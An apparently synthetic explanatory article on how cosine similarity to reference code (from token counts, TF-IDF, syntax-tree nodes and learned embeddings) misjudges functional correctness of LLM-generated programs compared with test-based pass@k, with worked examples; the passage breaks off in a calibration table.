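# Cosine similarity to reference code as a measure of LLM code generation, and when it misjudges functional correctness

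## Two ways to score generated code

Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections that include source code, so they can write programs as well as prose. People who build, compare or buy these models need a way to tell how good the programs are. One automatic method is cosine similarity to reference code. A scoring tool turns the generated program and a known correct solution into two lists of numbers, treats each list as an arrow in space, and reports the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A score close to 1 means the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The main alternative is to run the generated program and check its results.

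Developers could also judge the code by reading it or working with it, but that takes time and money. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (Borst and Sobernig, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of tools that recommend code to programmers and found that the most common kind of evaluation involved no programmers. It is therefore important to know what the automatic scores measure.

### A task, a reference and a candidate

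Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the area of a rectangle from its width and height. One correct solution in the language Python has three lines:

```python
def area(w, h):
    a = w * h
    return a
```

A program that someone has accepted as a correct solution, and with which a scoring tool compares other programs, is a *reference*. The program that a model writes for the same task, and that now needs a score, is the *candidate*. A model might produce this one:

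```python
def area(width, height):
    return height * width
```

The candidate has different names, no intermediate variable and the factors in the other order, yet it returns the right area for any width and height. It has *functional correctness*, which means it does what the task requires on every allowed input, however the code is written. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, describes this property as capturing the intent of the request, and notes that requests in ordinary language are ambiguous and incomplete. The request above, for example, leaves open what should happen if the width is negative. Evaluators therefore use a more exact substitute for the intent, either a set of tests or a reference program.

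A *token* is the smallest meaningful unit of a program's text, such as a keyword, name, operator or bracket. The reference above has fifteen, not counting line breaks and indentation. An *identifier* is a token that names something. The identifiers here are `area`, `w`, `h` and `a`. The programmer could rename them without changing the calculation, though any code that calls `area` would need the new name. A *syntax tree*, built by a program called a parser, records how the tokens fit together. The reference's tree starts with a function definition, which branches into a parameter list, an assignment and a return statement. The assignment branches into the name `a` and the multiplication of `w` by `h`. A parse tree keeps every symbol, including the brackets and colon, while an abstract syntax tree drops the punctuation. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) explain in *CodeBLEU* that each node of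 an abstract syntax tree stands for a construct in the source code.

### Running the candidate

A *unit test* calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the output with the correct value. For the rectangle task, one test might require that `area(3, 4)` return 12. An *execution-based measure* scores a candidate by running it, usually on a set of unit tests, and the candidate commonly counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Incorrect code can still pass if the tests don't expose the error. For example, a candidate that adds width and height would fail on 3 and 4 but pass on 2 and 2. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that pass rates fell for almost every model after a large expansion of one popular test set.

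Models usually choose each next token partly at random, so the same request can yield a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The standard score takes this into account. *Pass@k* is the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled candidates passes all tests. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k candidates for each problem and count the problems for which at least one passes, but the result can vary a good deal from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n of candidates for each problem, count the number c that pass, and compute

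pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k candidates that contain nothing but failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

Suppose a model writes n = 5 candidates for a problem and c = 2 pass. For k = 1, three of the five possible picks are failures, so pass@1 = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. (With k = 1 the formula always reduces to c/n.) For k = 3, only one of the ten possible sets of three candidates consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the benchmark had a second problem on which all five candidates failed, that problem would score zero, and the averages would be 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.45 for pass@3. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k directly from the pass rate is biased. Here, that method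 would give 1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.784 for pass@3 instead of 0.9.

Published results depend heavily on the choice of k. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. A user would get the higher rate only with a selector that could pick out a working program from the 100 samples, which in effect means one that already knows the tests.

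Running unreviewed generated code is also risky, because it is often wrong and the models learn from public code, some of which is malicious. The OpenAI team therefore built a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program from altering the host machine or sending data over the network.

### Comparing the candidate with a reference

Similarity scoring doesn't require running the code. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form as a function that takes the candidate and the reference and returns a number, where a larger number is meant to indicate a better candidate. The paper adds that the ranking matters more than the values. The candidate closer in function to the reference should get the higher score, but whether the two scores are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.5 and 0.3 matters less.

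For cosine similarity, each program must first become a vector, that is, an ordered list of numbers. A *count vector* lists how often each token, token sequence or type of syntax-tree node occurs in the program. An *embedding* is a vector that a trained neural network produces for a token or for a whole program. Once there are two vectors a and b, the calculation is the same in either case:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

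The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The score ranges from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point in the same direction, and is 0 for vectors at a right angle. Counts are never negative, so count vectors score between 0 and 1.

In a two-dimensional example, the vector records only the number of loops and the number of conditional statements in a program. A reference with one loop and two conditionals has the vector (1, 2), and a candidate with two loops and one conditional has the vector (2, 1). The dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. A second candidate, with two loops and four conditionals, has the vector (2, 4). Its dot product with the reference is 10, and the product of the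 lengths, √5 × √20, is also 10, so the cosine is exactly 1. This candidate has twice as many loops and conditionals as the reference but still gets a perfect score, because the cosine depends on the proportions among the coordinates and not on their size. This is convenient for comparing a short document with a long one on the same subject, but less suitable for programs. A candidate that repeats its whole body has the same proportions as one that does not, though running the steps twice may well change the result.

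### Why use similarity at all

The main argument for similarity scoring is that it takes less work and computing than running tests. Zhou and colleagues note that few datasets include hand-written tests because writing them takes so much labour. Naik adds that tests take time to run and require a sandbox and an environment in which the code can run. Setting up that environment can be the largest task, since a function from a real project may need particular library versions, a database or a network service. Ren and colleagues object that execution-based scoring has to suit each programming language, its compiler and the available computing resources. A similarity score needs one reference and some arithmetic, and the same procedure works for both Java and Python.

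Similarity can also score code that cannot run. Zhou and colleagues mention a candidate that consists of the first line of a loop without its body. A programmer might find this suggestion useful, but it is too incomplete to test.

Under the strict rule, a candidate that fails one test out of fifty gets the same zero as an empty file, whereas a similarity score can rise gradually. *CodeForge-MA* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a similarity score during training for this reason, since pass@1 is hard to interpret in the early stages, but did not use it to select models. Tests can also give partial credit, and the same paper's training procedure rewards the model according to the fraction of unit tests its program passes. Similarity has the further advantage of giving a graded score where there are no tests.

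Some evaluators use both methods. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) built *DevBench*, a set of 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. Each task has hidden checks and a reference that they call the golden completion. They draw five completions per task from each model and report pass@1 alongside the average cosine similarity to the golden completion. They include similarity because it is fast and scales across languages. The best of the nine models reached a pass@1 of 43.5%.

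### From translation scores to tests

Scoring code by its similarity to a reference came from machine translation, where researchers had relied since 2002 on BLEU, a score that compares a machine's translation with a human one. BLEU calculates the share of n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, in the machine's translation that also occur in the human one. It usually does this for runs of one to four words, combines the four shares into one number, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. BLEU and cosine similarity are calculated differently, but both are based on the assumption that a good output looks like the reference.

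Software researchers then began using translation systems to convert programs from one language to another, for example from Java to C#, and adopted BLEU along with the systems, as *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2019) recounts. They applied it to tokens instead of words. Work on generating code from descriptions also used BLEU. *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (2016) describes a system that wrote the code for cards in trading-card games, and reports both BLEU and the percentage of outputs identical to the reference. On one set of cards, the system's BLEU score was 65.6 out of 100, but only 4.5% of its outputs were identical. The paper acknowledges that code can be correct without matching the reference, but leaves testing by execution for later work, partly because some cards have random effects that a simple run cannot verify.

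Most datasets also had no tests, which was a practical obstacle. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, collected 18,356 C++ programs from programming competitions, along with their test cases, and scored their system by whether its programs passed. They noted that text matching treats `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` as different, although they do the same thing when `b` is a true-or-false value. Chen and colleagues later credited this work as a source of pass@k, though Kulal's team called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the number of programs the system may compile and try.

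BLEU-type scores were still the most popular choice in 2020, when Ren and colleagues tried to improve them with CodeBLEU, which gives keywords extra weight and also compares syntax trees and how values pass between variables. Evaluation shifted toward testing in 2021 with HumanEval, APPS and MBPP, three collections of programming problems with tests. Chen and colleagues argued that matching cannot account for the huge number of programs that do the same thing as a reference, and that developers judge code by testing it. They also found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped substantially.

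Tests have since become the norm. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the "de facto standard", and *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized" in research on code generation. But BLEU is still used because it is simple, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024). *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) supplements pass@k with two similarity scores that show how closely the output matches the reference in wording and structure.

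Kumarappan and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their average cosine score assesses "semantic equivalence", or sameness of meaning, even where the syntax differs. The rectangle task gives some reason to doubt this. With vectors that count every token, the correct candidate above, `height * width`, has a cosine of about 0.44 with the reference. A copy of the reference with `+` in place of `*`, which returns the wrong area for almost every rectangle, has a cosine of about 0.95. Other ways of building the vectors give other numbers, and a three-line program is an extreme case. But the cosine formula uses no information about what a program does when it runs, so whether closeness to one correct program shows that another is correct has to depend on the vectors and the kinds of programs being compared.

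## Cosine similarity computed from token and syntax-node counts

Count vectors are the simplest kind of vector to build. Scoring tools differ in what they count (single tokens, short sequences of tokens or characters, or nodes of the syntax tree) and in how they weight each count. These choices can change the same candidate's score from 0.17 to 1.00.

### From program to count vector

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 0 to n, and the reference does it with a loop:

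```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        s += i
    return s
```

In Python, `range(n + 1)` produces the numbers from 0 to n, because `range` stops one short of its argument. Candidate A is the same program with `range(n)`. It stops a number too early and returns 3 instead of 6 for n = 3. Candidate B uses a formula, in which `//` means division without a remainder:

```python
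def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

B is correct for every n that is not negative. Candidate C is the reference with every chosen name changed, and it does the same calculation:

```python
def add_up(limit):
    acc = 0
    for k in range(limit + 1):
        acc += k
    return acc
```

The tool first removes comments, since they don't affect what a program does, and then splits each program into tokens. Removing comments has to be a separate step because Python's standard *tokenize* module returns them as tokens. The module's behaviour is undefined for code that does not parse, which is a problem with unfinished candidates. Kumarappan and colleagues, for example, fall back on sequences of one to three characters when tokenisation fails. The module also produces tokens for line breaks and changes of indentation. Without those, the reference and C have 24 tokens each, A has 22 and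 B has 16.

The tool then counts. Each distinct token becomes one coordinate of the vector:

| Token | Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def`, `return` (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `(`, `)` (each) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `:` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `total` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `n` | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| `s` | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `i` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| `=`, `0`, `for`, `in`, `range`, `+=` (each) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
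| `+`, `1` (each) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `*`, `//`, `2` (each) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `add_up` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `limit`, `k` (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| `acc` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Sum of squares** | 40 | 38 | 26 | 40 |
| **Dot product with reference** | 40 | 38 | 21 | 22 |
| **Cosine with reference** | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

For B, `def`, `return`, `total`, `+` and `1` each add 1 to the dot product, each bracket adds 4, the colon adds 2 and `n` adds 6, which sums to 21. The cosine is 21 / √(40 × 26) = 0.65 for B, 38 / √(40 × 38) = 0.97 for A, and 22 / √(40 × 40) = 0.55 for C.

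Candidate A, the only wrong one, gets the highest score because it lacks only two of the reference's 24 tokens, even though their absence makes it incorrect. C is correct but scores lower because four of its names, which together occur eight times, differ from the reference's.

Repetition makes the penalty on C larger. The dot product multiplies counts, so the three occurrences of `s` contribute 9 of the 40 in the reference's sum of squares. BLEU, by contrast, counts a repeated sequence in the candidate at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, as *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) explains. A cosine tool can reduce the effect by replacing each count with 1 plus its natural logarithm, which turns 3 into 2.10, or by recording only whether a token is present.

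Settings that suit prose can cause problems with code. Many people would build these vectors with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. By default, its *TfidfVectorizer* keeps only tokens of two or more alphanumeric characters and ignores punctuation. This leaves only `def`, `total`, `for`, `in`, `range` and `return` from the reference. Candidate A is reduced to the same six words, so its score rises to 1.00.

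The score also depends on which texts are used to build the vocabulary. According to scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, the library ignores any word that did not occur in those texts. If the vocabulary comes from the reference alone, the new names in C disappear from its vector, and its score rises from 0.55 to 0.74. A published cosine score is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used to compute it.

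### What the counts leave out

A vector of single-token counts is often called a bag of words because it records a program's tokens but not their order. The expressions `a - b` and `b - a` have the same counts, so their cosine similarity is 1.00, but when a is 5 and b is 3, the first gives 2 and the second gives −2.

The same thing can happen with whole statements. If a candidate puts `s = 0` inside the loop of `total` instead of before it, the sum restarts from zero on every pass and the function returns n. If a candidate indents `return s` one level further, so that it belongs to the loop, the function stops after the first pass and returns 0. Both candidates score 1.00 because their token counts match those of the reference. Counting indentation tokens would not change the scores, because each candidate has as many of them as the reference, only in different places.

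Single-token counts also treat all different tokens as equally unrelated, so `+=` is no closer to `+` than to `range`. A candidate that has `s = s + i` where the reference has `s += i` behaves the same but scores 0.96, slightly below the faulty candidate A.

### Sequences of tokens and characters

To keep some of the token order, a tool can count n-grams, the runs of consecutive tokens that BLEU also uses. With runs of two, `a - b` contains `a -` and `- b`, while `b - a` contains `b -` and `- a`, so the expressions share no pairs. In practice, they would be part of a longer program. If each is the return value of a function that starts with `def diff(a, b):`, the functions share 8 of their 11 token pairs, and their cosine similarity is 8/11, or about 0.73.

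The calculation is otherwise the same, with one coordinate for each distinct pair of adjacent tokens. The reference for `total` has 23 pairs. Three of them, `( n`, `) :` and `: s`, occur twice, so the sum of squares is 17 + 3 × 4 = 29. Candidate A also has a sum of squares of 29, and its dot product with the reference is 27, so its cosine similarity is 27/29 = 0.93. B scores 0.54 and C 0.34. With runs of three tokens, A, B and C score 0.88, 0.38 and 0.17.

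Counting longer sequences also penalises rearrangements that don't change what the code does. A candidate that differs from the reference only in using `range(1 + n)` instead of `range(n + 1)` is correct and scores 1.00 with single tokens, but it scores 0.86 with pairs and 0.80 with triples, below the faulty candidate A both times. The swap removes four of the reference's pairs, whereas deleting `+ 1` removes only three. A changed token can affect two pairs or three triples, which is also why C's score falls so far.

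Some errors can't be detected with n-grams of any length. When the tool leaves out indentation, the candidate with `return s` inside the loop has the same token sequence as the reference, so every n-gram matches. Including indentation tokens would help, since they would appear in different token pairs.

Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, tested how long such sequences should be. They asked three language models to change the syntax, formatting and structure of 352 Java source files but keep the function. They then compiled the originals and the rewrites and recorded which sequences of one to six machine-level instructions occurred in each. A good similarity score is high for an original and its rewrite and low for files from unrelated projects. Their overall measure is the harmonic mean of the success rates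 on these two tasks.

Single instructions did worst, because unrelated programs use many of the same ones. Pairs did best, with an average of 0.830, followed by triples with 0.822, and performance declined gradually for longer sequences. A method that also considered the order of the sequences averaged only 0.276, in a comparison that left out single instructions. This supports using short sequences, but the results don't carry over directly to scoring source code. The sequences contain instructions but no variable names, so a change like the one in C would hardly matter. The team also chose the best cut-off for each setting using the same data on which it reported performance. Finally, the test involved recognising a common origin, not deciding whether a program was correct.

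Tools can also count sequences of characters, which gives partial credit for similar spelling. The names `total` and `totals` don't match as single tokens, but as pairs of characters, with a space added at each end, they share five pairs and have a cosine of 0.77. This helps when a model changes a name slightly, but it may also hide a real difference. For example, the functions `sin` and `sinh` calculate different things but score 0.67.

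### Common tokens and rarity weighting

Any two Python functions have a good deal in common simply because they are written in Python. The following one finds the longest word in a list:

```python
def longest(words):
    best = ""
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > len(best):
            best = w
    return best
```

This code has nothing to do with adding numbers, yet its single-token cosine with the reference for `total` is 24 / √(40 × 72) = 0.45. Brackets and colons contribute 18 of the 24 points in the dot product, and the rest come from `def`, `for`, `in`, `return` and `=`. C performs the same calculation as the reference and scores only 0.10 higher. A cosine of 0.45 therefore indicates much less similarity than the 0-to-1 scale might suggest.

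*CrystalBLEU* addresses the same problem in BLEU. According to the paper, unrelated programs may share many n-grams because of a language's wordy syntax and coding conventions. CrystalBLEU therefore removes the most frequent n-grams before comparing programs. In the original tests, it was 1.9 to 4.5 times better at distinguishing similar from dissimilar code than BLEU and an earlier variant of BLEU for code. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which uses this method to evaluate generated driving scenarios, removes the 500 most frequent n-grams.

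For count vectors, the usual method is TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. It reduces the influence of common tokens but does not remove them. Each count is multiplied by a weight that is larger for tokens found in fewer programs:

weighted count = count × idf(t), where idf(t) = ln[ (1 + N) / (1 + df(t)) ] + 1

N is the number of programs in a collection, and df(t) is the number of those that contain token t. This version is the default in scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*. The 1 at the end gives a token found in every program a nonzero weight.

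Suppose the collection consists of the reference, A, B, C and `longest`. An opening bracket occurs in all five, so its weight is ln(6/6) + 1 = 1. The name `s` occurs in two and gets ln(6/3) + 1 = 1.69, while `acc` occurs in one and gets ln(6/2) + 1 = 2.10. These weights lower the score of `longest` from 0.45 to 0.21, as intended, but they also lower B's score from 0.65 to 0.50 and C's from 0.55 to 0.31, while the faulty A stays at 0.97.

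This happens because the rare tokens in code are mostly names. A rare word in prose often indicates the subject of the text, and a name such as `invoice` may do the same in code. But a programmer could have chosen another name, and the weighting makes that choice count for more. The `+ 1` that A lacks consists of two very common tokens, so the weighting makes its absence count for less. A realistic collection would contain thousands of programs and give different figures, but `add_up` would still be much rarer than `+`.

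The choice of collection can also change the result. If a tool calculates the weights from only the reference and the candidate, every token found in both gets a weight of 1 and every other token gets 1.41. These weights don't reflect which tokens are common in code generally. They only increase the penalty for differences, and C scores 0.38.

*CIgrate* (2025) uses language models to convert the configuration files of services that automatically build and test software. It compares each generated file with a reference by taking the cosine of their TF-IDF vectors, and says the result captures "overall structural similarity". If the vectors count single tokens, the score measures shared vocabulary instead, because the vectors contain nothing about how the file is arranged. The paper also reports CrystalBLEU, which takes short token sequences into account. The TF-IDF weighting may not help either.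 In the Java experiment reported by Fedorov and colleagues, cosine similarity did slightly worse with TF-IDF than with plain counts.

### Counting syntax-tree nodes

A tool can count the types of nodes in the abstract syntax tree instead of tokens. *EFFIPAIR* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026) uses this method in a system that makes generated programs run faster. The system strips comments and top-level assertions (checks that stand outside any function), parses each Python program, and counts how often each type of node occurs, which gives a vector with 132 coordinates. It then scales each vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine.

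The tree of the reference for `total` has seven nodes for names. Attached to these are four nodes that mark a name as being read and three that mark it as being written. There are also two constants, two additions (`+` and `+=` both count) and ten other nodes that occur once each, such as the function definition and the loop. The sum of squares is 49 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 10 = 92. The next table compares the resulting scores with those from tokens:

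| Program | Single tokens | Token pairs | Token triples | TF-IDF | Node types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, `range(n)` (wrong) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| B, formula (correct) | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C, new names (correct) | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| `range(1 + n)` (correct) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `longest` (different task) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.94 |

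C now gets a perfect score, because a node's type shows that there is a name but not which one. For the same reason, a call to `min` is counted the same as a call to `max`. Node types also omit the values of constants, so a candidate with `range(n + 2)`, which adds one number too many, also scores 1.00.

The score of 0.94 for `longest` is more surprising. Almost every Python function reads and writes many names, and the three node types that represent these operations supply 107 of the 119 points in the dot product. The other nodes are better indicators of what kind of program it is, but they hardly affect the score. B, which solves the right task but has no loop and few names, scores only 0.70.

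These weaknesses do little harm in the system for which Hajizadeh and Jana built the vector. The system samples several programs for the same task and runs tests to find the correct ones. It then pairs the fastest correct program with the slowest correct one whose node-count cosine with it is at least 0.85, and a language model uses the differences between the two to write a faster version. The threshold is meant to exclude pairs like the reference and B, because the cause of a speed difference is easier to see when two programs share most of their code. Choosing similar pairs helped only slightly. On one benchmark, the full system scored higher than a version with random pairs for all four models tested, by 0.07 to 1.27 points, with scores between 74 and 91.

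Aroma, a code-search tool described in *MISIM* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), keeps more of the tree. It extracts hand-picked features from a simplified parse tree and compares programs by the dot product of their feature vectors. The extra detail does not always help. *MISIM* gives the example of two correct C++ programs that print the digits in a string. Aroma's tree records the number of statements in the main function, which is three for one program and eight for the other. The tree also uses the same label for the arguments of a function call and the condition of an `if` statement, which play different roles.

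## Cosine similarity computed from learned embeddings

Count vectors treat any two different tokens as equally unrelated. A neural network trained on millions of programs can capture similarities between tokens, because it learns which ones occur in similar contexts. Some scoring tools therefore compute the cosine between the network's vectors, called embeddings. This makes the score more tolerant of different wording but harder to interpret, because with some models two unrelated programs have a cosine above 0.9.

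### From tokens to one vector per program

A code model splits the program into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often breaking names into pieces, such as `sq` and `rt` for `sqrt`. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the sequence through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, so `n` ends up with different vectors in `range(n)` and `return n`. The individual coordinates of an embedding usually have no meaning on their own, unlike those of a count vector.

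The model produces one vector per token, but computing a single cosine requires one vector per program. *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two common solutions. With CodeBERT, a small model with 125 million parameters, the tool uses the 768-coordinate vector of a special marker token at the start of the sequence. With larger models such as Code Llama, the tool pools the token vectors by taking the average or maximum in each coordinate.

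Averaging token vectors loses information. A program with token vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) has the average (1, 1), and one with token vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) has the average (1.5, 1.5). These averages point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, although the programs share no token vector. Averaging also dilutes small changes. If one token's vector changes in a 200-token program, the average moves by only 1/200 of that change. In a real model, the neighbouring vectors change a little too, because each reflects its context, but the effect of a single wrong operator is still diluted by everything that stayed the same.

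Input length limits can also hide errors. CodeBERT accepts about 500 tokens, and a tool that truncates longer code will give the same score whether or not the removed part contains an error.

### CodeBERTScore: matching token by token

CodeBERTScore, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the token vectors separate. It puts the task description before both the reference and the candidate and runs each through a CodeBERT model. It then discards the description's vectors, though the description has already influenced the vectors of the code. It also discards the vectors of brackets, dots, commas and other punctuation but keeps those of arithmetic operators. This rule would also discard the vectors of comparison operators such as `<`, leaving only their effect on neighbouring tokens.

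The tool next computes the cosine between every remaining candidate token c and every remaining reference token r, and finds the best match for each token:

P = average over candidate tokens c of [ max over reference tokens r of cos(c, r) ]

R = average over reference tokens r of [ max over candidate tokens c of cos(c, r) ]

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

Precision (P) is low if the candidate contains code with no counterpart in the reference. Recall (R) is low if the candidate lacks code the reference contains. F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F3 gives recall more weight.

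Suppose the reference is `math.sqrt(x)` and the candidate is `x ** 0.5`, which also calculates a square root. Without punctuation, the reference has the tokens `math`, `sqrt` and `x`, and the candidate has `x`, `**`, `0` and `5`. The cosines in this table are invented, and `sqrt` is kept whole for simplicity:

| | `x` | `**` | `0` | `5` | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `math` | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
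| `sqrt` | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| `x` | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| **Best match** | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | |

The recall is the average of the last column, 0.75, and the precision is the average of the bottom row, 0.80. This gives an F1 of 0.77 and an F3 of 0.75. Exact matching would find only `x` in common. Zhou and colleagues show that their real model aligns this pair similarly, matching the pieces of `sqrt` with the `0` and the `5`.

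The choice between F1 and F3 matters more when a candidate is incomplete or too long. If a candidate stops halfway, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, F1 is 0.75 and F3 is 0.63. If it contains the whole reference plus a lot of extra code, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, F1 is still 0.75 but F3 is 0.94. Zhou and colleagues used F3 in their experiments on correctness, so extra code lowered scores only slightly there, even though one extra statement can change what a program returns. Several tokens may also share the same best match, so each copy of a repeated statement can match well.

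The score also depends on whether the tool weights tokens by their rarity, as TF-IDF does, and on which layer of the model the vectors come from. Zhou and colleagues chose the layer separately for each language, using the seventh for Java and the tenth for C++, for example.

Matching in context helps in some cases. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the reference is a Java function that returns the position of an object in a list. One candidate only checks whether the object is in the list, and another finds its position with a different kind of loop. BLEU gives the wrong candidate the higher score, while CodeBERTScore ranks the correct one higher. CodeBERTScore also agreed with test results better than BLEU did in all four languages tested.

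### What training rewards

CodeBERTScore uses models trained by masked language modelling, which hides some tokens and trains the model to predict them from the rest. If the operator in `s += i` were hidden, both `+=` and `-=` would be plausible. Because the two operators occur in similar surroundings, training tends to give them similar vectors, although their effects are opposite. Names are very useful for prediction. For example, if a loop begins with `for invoice in`, the next word is probably `invoices`. The models were not trained to recognise equivalent programs, and this kind of training never runs the code or compares outputs.

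Models for code search usually receive contrastive training as well, often on pairs of functions and their comments. Suppose a batch contains m comments. Let s₁ be the cosine between a function and its own comment, and s₂ to sₘ its cosines with the comments of other functions. A common loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ)) ]

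where τ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the function moves closer to its own comment than to the others. Shared words are an easy way to achieve this, since a function named `sort_users` probably belongs with a comment about sorting users. The other comments in the batch mostly describe quite different functions, so the model rarely has to distinguish a correct function from a copy with one wrong operator.

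The formula also shows that the loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so training does not fix their absolute level. If every cosine rose by 0.1, the numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor, and the loss would not change.

Embedding models differ greatly in how much their cosine similarity scores reflect style and how much they reflect function. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two search tasks, both ranked by cosine. The functional task used 3,712 programming problems, each with one solution in each of C++, Java and Python. Given a solution in one language, the model had to find the solutions to the same problem in the other two. In the style task, it had to find programs by the same author. A search succeeded if a right answer appeared among the first ten results.

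| Model | Same problem, other language | Same author |
|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 0.996 | 0.481 |
| Voyage-Code-3 | 0.985 | 0.471 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.500 | 0.948 |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 0.142 | 0.973 |
| UniXcoder | 0.126 | 0.888 |

Across all 14 models, the two success rates had a correlation of −0.932. Authors differ in how they name variables, format code and choose constructions, so a model that groups programs by author is responding largely to features that a correctness score should ignore. UniXcoder groups programs by author even though it was built for code, so the label "code embedding" is a poor guide to whether a model ignores these features.

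The best models' near-perfect results are evidence that an embedding can capture which problem a program addresses. They are weaker evidence that it can capture whether the program is correct, because the models had to pick out the right problem from thousands, and Sun and colleagues did not add faulty solutions to the same problem as decoys.

### Why unrelated programs score high

Many models produce vectors that lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property called anisotropy. Suppose two programs have the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). The first coordinate is the same for every program, so it can't help distinguish them, but it contributes 100 to the dot product, and the cosine is 100/101 = 0.99. If the average vector of a large collection is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

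Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured this effect with solutions to competition problems in 11 languages. They averaged each program's token vectors and computed the cosines of 10,000 random pairs at every layer of three code models. Even at the layer where the vectors were most spread out, the mean cosine was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder. At the layers where they were least spread out, it was between 0.95 and 0.98. Program length also distorted the comparison, since languages whose solutions differed more in length tended to have lower similarities.

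A few dominant directions can cause much of the problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) studied 19 models on ordinary sentences. In GPT-2, a single coordinate held 41% of the variance, and the mean cosine between two random sentences was 0.996. Removing the ten strongest directions from the nine models with the most crowded vectors raised the mean rank correlation between cosine and the correct labels from 0.324 to 0.417. The same step lowered the correlation by 0.014 in the ten models with well-spread vectors, because their strongest directions contained useful information.

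Cosine similarity can still rank code well when embeddings are crowded together, because a ranking can use small differences between cosines. In *Isotropy Matters*, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024) trained CodeBERT contrastively for code search and measured how evenly its vectors filled the space, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Python functions, this value rose only from 0.006 to 0.067, but search quality rose from 0.001 to 0.500, on a scale where 1 means that the right function always comes first.

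Whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary about equally in all directions, improved search much further for some models. With Code Llama, Python search quality rose from 0.017 to 0.416. Whitening made no difference in Python for CodeT5+, whose vectors were already better spread.

### Calibrating a score

A cosine of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning. A simple correction is to measure the average score b of unrelated programs and rescale:

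calibrated score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Unrelated programs now average 0, and identical ones still score 1. Zhou and colleagues computed b from random pairs of unrelated programs and obtained 0.78 for Java and 0.76 for C++. The next table applies the formula to two raw scores, with the Java value and the lowest averages that Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy found:

| Source of the baseline | b | Raw 0.80 becomes | Raw 0.95 becomes |
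|---|---|---|---|
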